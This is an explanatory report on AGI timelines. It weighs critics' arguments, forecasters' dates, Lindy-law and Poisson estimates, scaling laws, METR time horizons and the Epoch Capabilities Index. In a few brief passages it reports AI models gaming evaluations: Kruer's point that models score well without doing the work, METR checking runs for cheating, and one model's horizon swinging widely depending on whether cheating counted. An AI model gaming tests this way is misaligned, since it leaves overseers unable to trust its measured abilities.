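Chollet's argument starts from his 2019 definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". It measures how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience, with more credit for tasks unlike those it has met before. If two programs play chess equally well, one after ten million games and the other after a thousand, the second is far more intelligent by this standard. With enough data, developers can train a system to perform well at almost any single task, so even a long list of high scores may be weak evidence of intelligence. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprints an older remark in which he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He complained that the industry had concentrated too heavily on language models.

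Of the four critics, Chollet has had to revise his position the most. ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded to test for this kind of efficiency, had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI to work out an unfamiliar game. GPT-6 Astra then needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels in its test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet reviewed in draft, acknowledges that the expectation was wrong and describes Astra as a step change. It does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals.

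This is stronger evidence than most record scores, because the critics had predicted the opposite. Still, the test counts only the moves made inside each game. Chollet's definition also counts what a system knew before it started, and Astra had already trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Someone who includes that training can still say Astra learns slowly. Supporters of the engineering view would answer that people have a head start too, from evolution and childhood, and nobody knows how to compare the two.

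### Unreliable generalisation

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than two decades that neural networks work well near their training examples and fail unpredictably further away. For example, a program that follows the rule for multiplication gets numbers of any length right, while a network that has learned from examples may do well on short numbers and go wrong on longer ones. Marcus therefore wants to combine networks with symbolic methods, such as explicit rules and logic, which he calls neurosymbolic AI. In an interview at the Bug Bash 2026 conference, summarised in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he said that the big companies were already quietly doing this, for instance in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, while insisting in public that scaling was enough.

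Marcus (2026) applied the same argument when the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help in November 2026. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but compared it to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to little outside chess. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and he and Claude had relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Marcus pointed out that medicine, for example, has nothing comparable.

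This argument partly supports the engineering view. If a language model with a proof checker counts as neurosymbolic AI, developers have already added the component Marcus said was missing, without a scientific discovery. And Lean only checks proofs, so something else had to find this one. To keep his conclusion, Marcus has to claim that other fields need symbolic components that nobody knows how to build. That is plausible for work that no program can check.

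Marcus hasn't changed his overall position either, but he has left some room for doubt. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the system behind them might be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or might equally be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that worked only in mathematics. He couldn't tell which because OpenAI had published too little.

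Jay Kruer makes a more practical version of the argument in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (Kruer, 2026). Kruer grants that the laboratories can teach a model almost any specific task if someone can clearly define success. But small changes to the task cause the model to fail or to find a way to score well without doing the work. The remedy is a rigorous specification, which few experts can write and which can cost more than doing the job directly. Kruer says chip projects typically employ about three specification and validation engineers for every designer. Pure mathematics is the best case for AI because the statement of a theorem is already a rigorous specification.

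Kruer's argument can hold even if no discovery is missing. If the recipe works for any well-specified task, the route is known and what remains is the expensive work of specifying the tasks, which makes AGI look more like controlled fusion than alchemy. The obvious objection is that models will help write the specifications. People would still have to check that each specification describes the right task, but checking is usually less work than writing.

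### Open problems that come before AGI

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a monograph without experiments, Boris Kriuk (2026) argues that pursuing AGI directly is premature because too many underlying problems remain open. He says a system would need to handle many tasks, adapt to new ones without a person retuning it, and change its own structure to suit the problem. He thinks scaling has come a long way without reaching AGI, because it has achieved the first, part of the second and almost none of the third. For example, a transformer remains a transformer even when the problem suits a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions.

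Kriuk then lists seven problems that any AGI would need to have largely solved. The last column of the table gives a reply that supporters of the engineering view could make.

| Problem | Where Kriuk thinks things stand | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from limited data | Most tasks still take far more experience than a person needs, and no agreed theory explains how to close the gap. | In ARC Prize's games, Astra needed fewer moves than people. |
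| Generalising beyond the training data | Performance drops unpredictably, and nobody can say in advance when generalisation will work. | Broader training leaves fewer situations outside the data. |
| Combining known concepts in new ways | Researchers can't easily tell real combination from memorised patterns. | Memorisation is a poor explanation for new proofs. |
| Continual learning | Networks forget old tasks as they learn new ones, and the remedies are partial. | Khoja and Hiscott expect one standard breakthrough to be enough. |
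| Knowing what one doesn't know | Models give confident answers to questions they can't handle, and scale doesn't reliably cure this. | Some models invent far fewer answers than others, so developers can reduce the problem. |
| Inferring what people want | Models take instructions too literally, or rely on people to tune them towards the intended meaning. | Models already do useful work from vague requests. |
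| Adapting without human help | When conditions change, people have to adjust the system. | Agents already write their own notes and tools for unfamiliar tasks. |

Some replies are weaker than others. Broader training doesn't help explain when a model will fail, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to leave it unsupervised. The reply on continual learning is only a forecast.

From this list Kriuk argues in three steps. Most of the problems, he says, come down to a failure to adapt without human help. Researchers can measure progress on adaptation by counting the settings that people still have to choose. His "adaptivity index" is

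α = (1 − *h*/*h*max) × ρ,

where *h* is the number of settings people must choose for the system, *h*max is the number for a hand-built specialist, and ρ is the system's performance relative to that specialist. If the specialist needs fifty choices and a new system needs ten and performs 90% as well, the index is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In the last step he offers the laboratories a dilemma. If they solve the adaptation problems on the way to AGI, they would get there faster by working on them by name. If they hope to do without solving them, they are relying on scale, which he has already rejected.

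The list is useful, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Engineers often succeed without an agreed theory. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot began the theory of how they turn heat into work, and language models write grammatical English although linguists still argue about how grammar works. The point about decision trees is also weaker than it looks, because an agent can write a decision-tree program and run it.

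Kriuk's definition of a narrow system is more problematic. He calls a system narrow if a person outside it has to change its behaviour whenever circumstances require it. By that definition, an employee who needs a manager to explain each new procedure is narrow too. He adds that far more people work on a leading model in 2026 than worked on a narrow one in 2016. That is surely true, but one leading model now does the work of many narrow ones, so the human effort per task may well have fallen.

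Even if all three steps were sound, they would show only that laboratories should name these problems and work on them directly. A laboratory could do so and still finish in five years.

### The AAAI survey

People who hold the research view often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society. The AAAI published it in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research, and 475 people responded, most of them academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

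People draw broader conclusions from the survey question than it supports. Khoja, Hiscott and Altman all expect AGI soon but think it still needs at least one breakthrough, so they could have sided with the 76%. The survey is decent evidence that specialists did not believe in scaling alone, but it offers little evidence of whether they expected the remaining ideas to take three years or thirty. The meaning of "current AI approaches" was also changing, since the first reasoning models were only about six months old.

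The survey also predates the results of 2026, including Astra and the mathematical proofs. Some respondents would probably answer differently now, though others may think, like Marcus, that success in mathematics shows little about anything else.

### AGI as a promotional fiction

Another line of criticism is about money and motives. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that AGI works as a fiction that attracts capital. In ordinary hype, promoters promise a product soon, and people find out fairly quickly whether it works. In "deep hype", they promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can check the promise now and investment continues. A promise as specific as insulin, which had one definite use, is hard to rescue if it fails, but promoters of something as broad as AGI can appeal to many kinds of investor and change what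 they mean by it after a disappointment.

The way people talk about AGI gives this some support. An unnamed researcher quoted by 商傳媒 said that to venture capitalists, AGI means anything that gets a company they have backed to a valuation of $10 billion. *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* criticises investors for betting on some company eventually building AGI instead of backing sound business plans. Brockman's remark at Astra's launch, "Welcome to the AGI era", also fits the description. No test result could prove it wrong because, as Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, it was a claim about a historical period that people may recognise only in retrospect.

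This criticism gives good reason to discount executives' announcements and the size of their funding rounds, but it can't show that AGI is far off. Belsunces Gonçalves largely takes the lack of technical feasibility for granted. Promoters of British railways in the 1840s made absurd claims and many investors lost their savings, but thousands of miles of track were built. Some promises about AI, such as OpenAI's date for a fully autonomous researcher, are also easy to check.

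The critics have interests of their own. LeCun and Sutton have both founded companies that stand to gain if language models fall short. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre Lebrun, wants the industry to stop using the term AGI, and 商傳媒 suggests he may want this partly to present the company as the scientific alternative.

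## Whether a missing breakthrough means a long wait

Demis Hassabis thinks AGI still needs new ideas, but he expects it within two or three years. Andrej Karpathy thinks researchers can already see most of the problems, yet in October 2025 he expected solving them to take about a decade. As with the atomic bomb and fusion, knowing whether the remaining work is research or engineering doesn't settle the date. Much depends on how many breakthroughs are missing and how often such breakthroughs happen.

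### New ideas and an early date

Hassabis sets a high standard for AGI. He defines it as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has", according to the transcript in Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis*, because the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. At Davos in January 2026 he said that one or two more breakthroughs were missing, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026). He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" and that models also needed better memory and more efficient use of the text in front of them. But he called LeCun's view that transformers are a dead end "clearly wrong", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), and he seems to expect standard breakthroughs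 rather than a paradigm shift.

Hassabis's forecast for AGI moved much closer during 2026. At the start of the year he expected it in five to ten years at the earliest, according to heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April he thought it very likely within five years, and that in June he said three to five. In October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years, adding "I'm updating nearer and nearer", Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Kanchwala warns that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. Even so, two to three years from October means 2028 or 2029, and that change is too large to be explained by the few months that had passed.

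The reason for the change is less clear. Google DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome in October, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), so Hassabis was not announcing that the missing breakthroughs had been made. 澎湃新闻 traces his confidence partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May and planned its first human trial by the end of the year. The company's progress would be weak support for that confidence, because a system that designs good drug molecules needs no lasting memory of its own work, and continual learning was the problem he had singled out in January.

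Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 would try to work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Almost nobody alive could pass it, so a machine might fail and still match capable humans. If one did pass, it could presumably make paradigm shifts on its own.

Ilya Sutskever also thinks a discovery is missing, but he has given a much wider range of dates. He co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he told Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and that another age of research was beginning. He wanted models that learn as efficiently as people do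 and estimated that they were five to twenty years away. He had ideas about how to build them but said he couldn't discuss them freely. After some people took him to mean that scaling was finished, he clarified that it would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder (2025).

Hassabis replied in January that "we never left the age of research". If he is right, laboratories were doing research all along, and the rate of breakthroughs from 2020 to 2025 is a fair guide to the next few years. If laboratories neglected research for those five years, a return to it could bring new ideas faster than the recent record suggests.

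Sutskever's own company, Safe Superintelligence, had moved on to scaling by the following summer. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," he said on 27 July 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment that would give the company about ten times as much computing power. NVIDIA had seen the company's secret research before investing, which is some evidence of its promise, although NVIDIA also sells the chips. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) noted that the company had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or paper, so outsiders had almost nothing to judge by. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation that the company's first model updates its own weights while it reads. If true, that would be a form of continual learning.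 But the article relied on unnamed experts and on an investor who expected a launch within days, and no launch seems to have followed.

### Known problems and a later date

Karpathy's estimate of a decade comes from his engineering experience. In his own interview with Patel in October 2025, he complained that agents couldn't use a computer well enough and forgot what people told them. He considered these problems solvable but difficult, and thought the industry should talk about a decade of agents instead of a year. He also listed continual learning as a problem, so he didn't think every solution was already known.

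Andrej Karpathy spent five years working on self-driving cars at Tesla, where he learned what he calls the "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work as the first. Suppose each nine takes two years. A team with a convincing demonstration at 90% would then need eight more years to reach 99.999%, even if it already had every idea it needed.

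How far this applies to AGI depends on the work. A car that makes a serious mistake on one trip in a hundred is useless, but a law firm can use a research assistant with that error rate if somebody checks the results. The automation of programming has moved faster than expected from the march of nines. In January 2026 Karpathy wrote that agents were doing about 80% of his own coding, up from about 20% in November. But programming is one of the easiest kinds of work for a machine to check, and he was still correcting the results himself, so the change is weak evidence of how long the rest will take.

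### Alexander's argument about new paradigms

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the idea that AGI must be far off if it needs a new paradigm. Many people reach that conclusion by reasoning that language models can't become AGI, so a new paradigm is needed. Alexander accepts that need for the sake of argument and asks how big the new idea would have to be.

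Alexander pictures AI methods as a family tree, with language models and AGI as two branches. The further back they split, the more researchers still have to invent. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. If LeCun or Marcus is right about what is missing, the new idea might be about as big as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010.

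To estimate the wait he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Alexander gives only the results, but a short derivation reproduces them. Suppose the last comparable advance came *T* years ago, and that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between that advance and the next. The remaining wait is longer than *Y* years exactly when the time already gone is less than *T*/(*T* + *Y*) of the whole gap. Since every fraction is equally likely,

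P(wait > *Y*) = *T* / (*T* + *Y*).

Setting this to one half gives *Y* = *T*, so the median wait equals the time since the last such advance. Setting it to three quarters gives *Y* = *T*/3, so there is a 25% chance that the next advance arrives within a third of that time. The table applies the rule as of 2026. Alexander discusses the rows for 2017 and 2010.

| Advance of the same size as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | Chance within five years |
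|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years | 71% |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 36% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years | 8% |

Alexander stresses the 25% column. Someone who thinks AGI needs a paradigm shift as big as the transformer or deep learning should still give that shift a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, about when people who think language models are enough expect AGI. He doesn't mention that the same rule gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance as big as the transformer. Forecasters with a late median often still see a serious chance of an early date. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, whose median for full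 automation is 2040, sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo sees more than 50%.

### How far to trust the rule

The answer depends heavily on which advances go on the list. Someone applying the rule in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer network of 1967, would have expected the next advance of that size in about nine years, just as Alexander does now, counting from the transformer. The next entry on his list is deep learning in 2010, so the wait would have been 34 years. Under the rule, a wait that long has a 21% chance, so this one case does little to refute it. But Alexander leaves out backpropagation, the method for adjusting the weights in many-layered networks, which became widely known in 1986. If it is added to the list, the wait from 1976 is ten years, close to the nine expected under the rule.

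A more serious problem is that the rule estimates when *some* advance of a given size will arrive, while AGI may need a particular one. The next idea as big as the transformer could greatly improve robotics or chip design without improving models' memory. If only half of such advances would supply the missing piece, the chance of having it within five years is well below 36%.

Growing research effort suggests a shorter wait. The rule is based on calendar years, but ideas presumably come from people and experiments, and far more people work on AI now than in 2017. If total effort grows by 20% a year, the field will do as much work in the next three and a quarter years as it did in the past nine. If the next big idea takes as much effort as the last, the median wait then drops from nine years to a little over three.

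The next breakthrough may well take more effort than the last, since researchers tend to find the easier ideas first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Alexander replies that fields usually grow as their problems get harder, so the time between advances stays about the same. Chips fit this fairly well, because the doubling continued for decades. In the example with 20% growth, the two effects cancel if the next idea takes about five times as much effort as the last, which brings the wait back to almost nine years. Nobody knows the real multiple for AI. Alexander gives no measurements, but he thinks growth will outpace the rising difficulty, especially once AI does some of the research, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

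Developers must then scale up whatever they find. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander argues that laboratories spent most of that time building up computing power and, because they now have it, could quickly use a new method in a very large training run. That is plausible for a method that runs on the same chips and learns from the same text. A method that learns from robots moving around would need years of new data, and developers would have to build the robots first. If scaling up takes even two years, an idea must arrive within three years to be scaled up within five. For an advance like the transformer, the chance of arriving in time then falls from 36% to 25%.

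Alexander also thinks new paradigms tend to take over when scaling the old one stops bringing gains. Laboratories have little reason to gamble on an alternative while language models keep improving. If progress stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried proposals they already had, before progress resumed at the old rate. He would therefore extrapolate current trends even if language models can't get all the way to artificial general intelligence. This expectation of a quick recovery is the most doubtful part of his case. On Sutskever's account, scores can keep rising while something important is still missing, in which case laboratories would see no stall to prompt them to look elsewhere. The estimate of a few months is also a guess. After interest in neural networks fell away around 1970, existing proposals sat unused for well over a decade.

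So the argument shows that needing a new paradigm is not enough reason to rule out AGI in the next ten years. It gives much less support to a forecast of AGI by 2030, since even in the transformer row, the odds are nearly two to one against that advance arriving within five years.

### Several breakthroughs in a row

All of these figures assume that one advance is enough. Suppose instead that AGI needs several, that researchers can't start on one until they have finished the one before, and that each takes seven years on average. Seven years is the gap between deep learning and the transformer on Alexander's list. If breakthroughs arrive at random at a steady average rate, like calls to a switchboard, the number expected in five years is μ = 5/7, or about 0.71, and

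P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−μ) ≈ 51%

P(at least two) = 1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ) ≈ 16%

P(at least three) = 1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ + μ²/2) ≈ 4%.

Two people who agree about the pace of research can therefore give probabilities of AGI within five years that differ by more than a factor of ten, if one thinks a single breakthrough is missing and the other thinks three are.

The result also depends on whether the breakthroughs are pursued in sequence or at the same time. If separate teams can pursue them all at once, each has its own 51% chance, and if they are independent, the chance of achieving them all is the product of those chances. If AI doubles the speed of the search, the average wait falls to three and a half years.

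| Breakthroughs needed | One after another | In parallel | One after another, twice as fast | In parallel, twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | 51% | 76% | 76% |
| Two | 16% | 26% | 42% | 58% |
| Three | 4% | 13% | 17% | 44% |

Some research problems can be worked on in parallel, while others depend on earlier advances. One group can work on continual learning while another builds world models. But reasoning models had to wait for more reliable underlying models, and adding staff to work on reasoning alone would not have helped much.

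The doubled-speed columns also apply to smaller breakthroughs at the present speed. Alexander lists two advances in the seven years after the transformer, the chatbots of 2022 and the reasoning models of 2024, or one every three and a half years. Hassabis's one or two missing breakthroughs sound about that size. At that pace, the chance of finding one within three years is about 58%, and the chance of finding two is about 21% in sequence or 33% in parallel. His forecast of two to three years is reasonable if only one breakthrough is missing. If two are missing, he must expect research to go faster than it has, or know of work already well advanced, as the head of a leading laboratory might.

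Nobody knows the average wait between breakthroughs, and that uncertainty makes several breakthroughs in a short time more likely. Suppose the true average is equally likely to be three and a half years or fourteen. The chance of one breakthrough within five years hardly changes, at 53%, but the chance of three in sequence more than doubles, from 4% to 9%. Nearly all of that 9% comes from the possibility that the average is three and a half years.

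AI may not be able to double the pace, even if it greatly speeds up part of the work. If AI makes half of a research project ten times faster but leaves the other half unchanged, say because people still have to wait for long training runs, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast.

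## What capability trends show

Forecasters can plot how much models could do at each date and extend the line without knowing which breakthroughs are missing or what caused past improvement. Most of these lines have risen steeply for years, but how much they show about AGI depends on what they measure.

### Scaling laws

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers train it with more computation. Researchers call this error the loss. It is lower the more probability the model gives to the words that actually come next, averaged over a large body of text. It roughly follows a power law,

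*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*),

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the amount of computation, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Kaplan and colleagues put *b* at about 0.05. Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Later versions of the formula add a constant for the part of the loss that no training can remove, since nobody's next word is fully predictable.

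Developers can use scaling laws to predict the result of a large training run before they pay for it. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, but wrote that some of the model's abilities remained hard to predict.

A model can gain an ability suddenly even when its loss barely changes, partly because the loss is an average over all words, and few words depend on any particular ability. If one word in a million is the answer to a long multiplication, a model could go from always getting these wrong to always getting them right with almost no change in its loss. Errors also compound over a long task, so small gains in reliability can look like a new ability. On a task of fifty steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in about 0.5% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will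 succeed in 61%. Someone who knew the number of steps could have predicted this jump, but nobody knows how many steps it takes to run a company or find a good research question.

The scaling law is good evidence that more computation will keep improving prediction, but weak evidence about which abilities will follow. It also describes pretraining, while much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning. Researchers have to test models on tasks to find out what the models can do.

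### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

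1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates.
3. It puts the model in a scaffold with suitable tools and runs it six times on each task. Staff then check the runs for cheating.
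4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
5. It finds the human time at which the curve passes through 50%, which is the model's 50% time horizon, and does the same for 80%.

The curve is logistic, an S-shape that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *s* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. METR first put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points imply that *s* is about 0.8. If the same curve held at the far end, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take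 many more tasks, most of them very short.

People often misread these numbers. The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

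Kwa and colleagues attribute the horizon's growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work. Under that model, halving the failure rate doubles the horizon without any new ability, which fits the engineering view well. But the model is only approximate. It would put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 44 minutes, well above the measured 25.

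### The latest values

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
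| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | human times mostly estimated |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the figure for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Astra's figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues introduced in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that METR estimated, rather than measured, how long most of these newer tasks take humans.

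The doubling time depends on the starting date and on the tasks.

| Period | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The "since 2019" figure for the enlarged set uses the old estimates for the earliest models. Faisal reports that Kinniment and colleagues' update puts the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at a seven-month doubling time.

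METR's enlarged task set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, mainly because the estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for newer models rose. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

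Another reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), found a kink in the relation between how long tasks take humans and how often models succeed at them, in the range of 2 to 30 minutes. Doubling the time a task takes humans therefore doesn't always make it harder for a model by the same amount.

The longest time horizons are the least certain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the 228 tasks, and Metavert reports that only five of those tasks take a person that long. METR had timed people on five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) would not endorse any figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to Metavert.

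### A worked extrapolation

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated in 2025 that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours makes a convenient starting point for repeating the calculation. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8.

At seven months per doubling, that takes about 27 months from February 2026, until spring 2028. At four months per doubling, it takes about 15 months, until spring 2027. Uncertainty about the starting point matters as much as uncertainty about the pace.

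| Opus 4.6's true horizon | Doublings to a month | At seven months each | At four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 35 months | 20 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 27 months | 15 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 9 months | 5 months |

Astra provides a rough check. The increase from 12 hours in February to a 40-hour work week in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months. METR measured the two models on different tasks, so the close match with the faster trend may be partly luck. Reaching a work month of roughly 160 hours would take about two more doublings.

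These dates are when models are projected to succeed at month-long tasks half the time. GPT-5's 80% horizon was between a fifth and a sixth of its 50% horizon, a difference of about two and a half doublings. If that ratio holds, models will reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks about ten months later on the faster trend, or seventeen months later on the slower one.

Even then, this wouldn't mean that AI can do a month of a programmer's job. METR points out that its human times are for people new to a project, such as freelancers, while an experienced employee already knows the code and the colleagues. Its tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. When METR's researchers judged whole pieces of work themselves instead of using automatic tests, the models did substantially worse. However, METR found similar exponential growth in several fields outside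 software, though from very different starting points.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 tests into one number. Few models have taken every test, and some tests are much harder than others, so averaging the scores wouldn't work. Epoch instead gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, on the same scale, and chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores. A model's expected score on a test is 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty, and rises along an S-shaped curve as ability exceeds difficulty. This makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests, provided that enough other models took both.

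Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 15 a year since. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Of the four measures of progress Epoch AI checked, three showed strong evidence of a speed-up, including METR's time horizons and an index made from mathematics tests.

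The evidence is good but has some weak points. Epoch AI warns that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, which makes the pace of progress before then uncertain too. It also describes the method for combining tests as an early attempt. The check for acceleration looks for one sudden break, but a real speed-up might be gradual.

Recent scores fit the faster pace. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Astra scored 166 in September 2026, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is a gain of 12 points in nine and a half months, or 15 a year. Progress may be faster inside Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that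 progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

If reasoning models caused the speed-up of 2024, the present pace depends on a breakthrough that nobody could have predicted from the earlier trend. This is a problem for the view that the trend will continue by itself. People who see AGI as a distant research goal can say that progress would have been slower without that idea. Those who see it as a near engineering problem can answer that such ideas have so far come often enough to sustain the trend, and that extrapolating it already assumes more of them.

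A single index also hides differences between fields. Astra has the highest overall score of the models Lee compared, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. And because most of the tests have answers that someone can mark, the index may rise while work without such answers improves much less. Two later models lead the index, yet neither met the standard that Epoch sets for its own employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

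### FrontierMath and saturation

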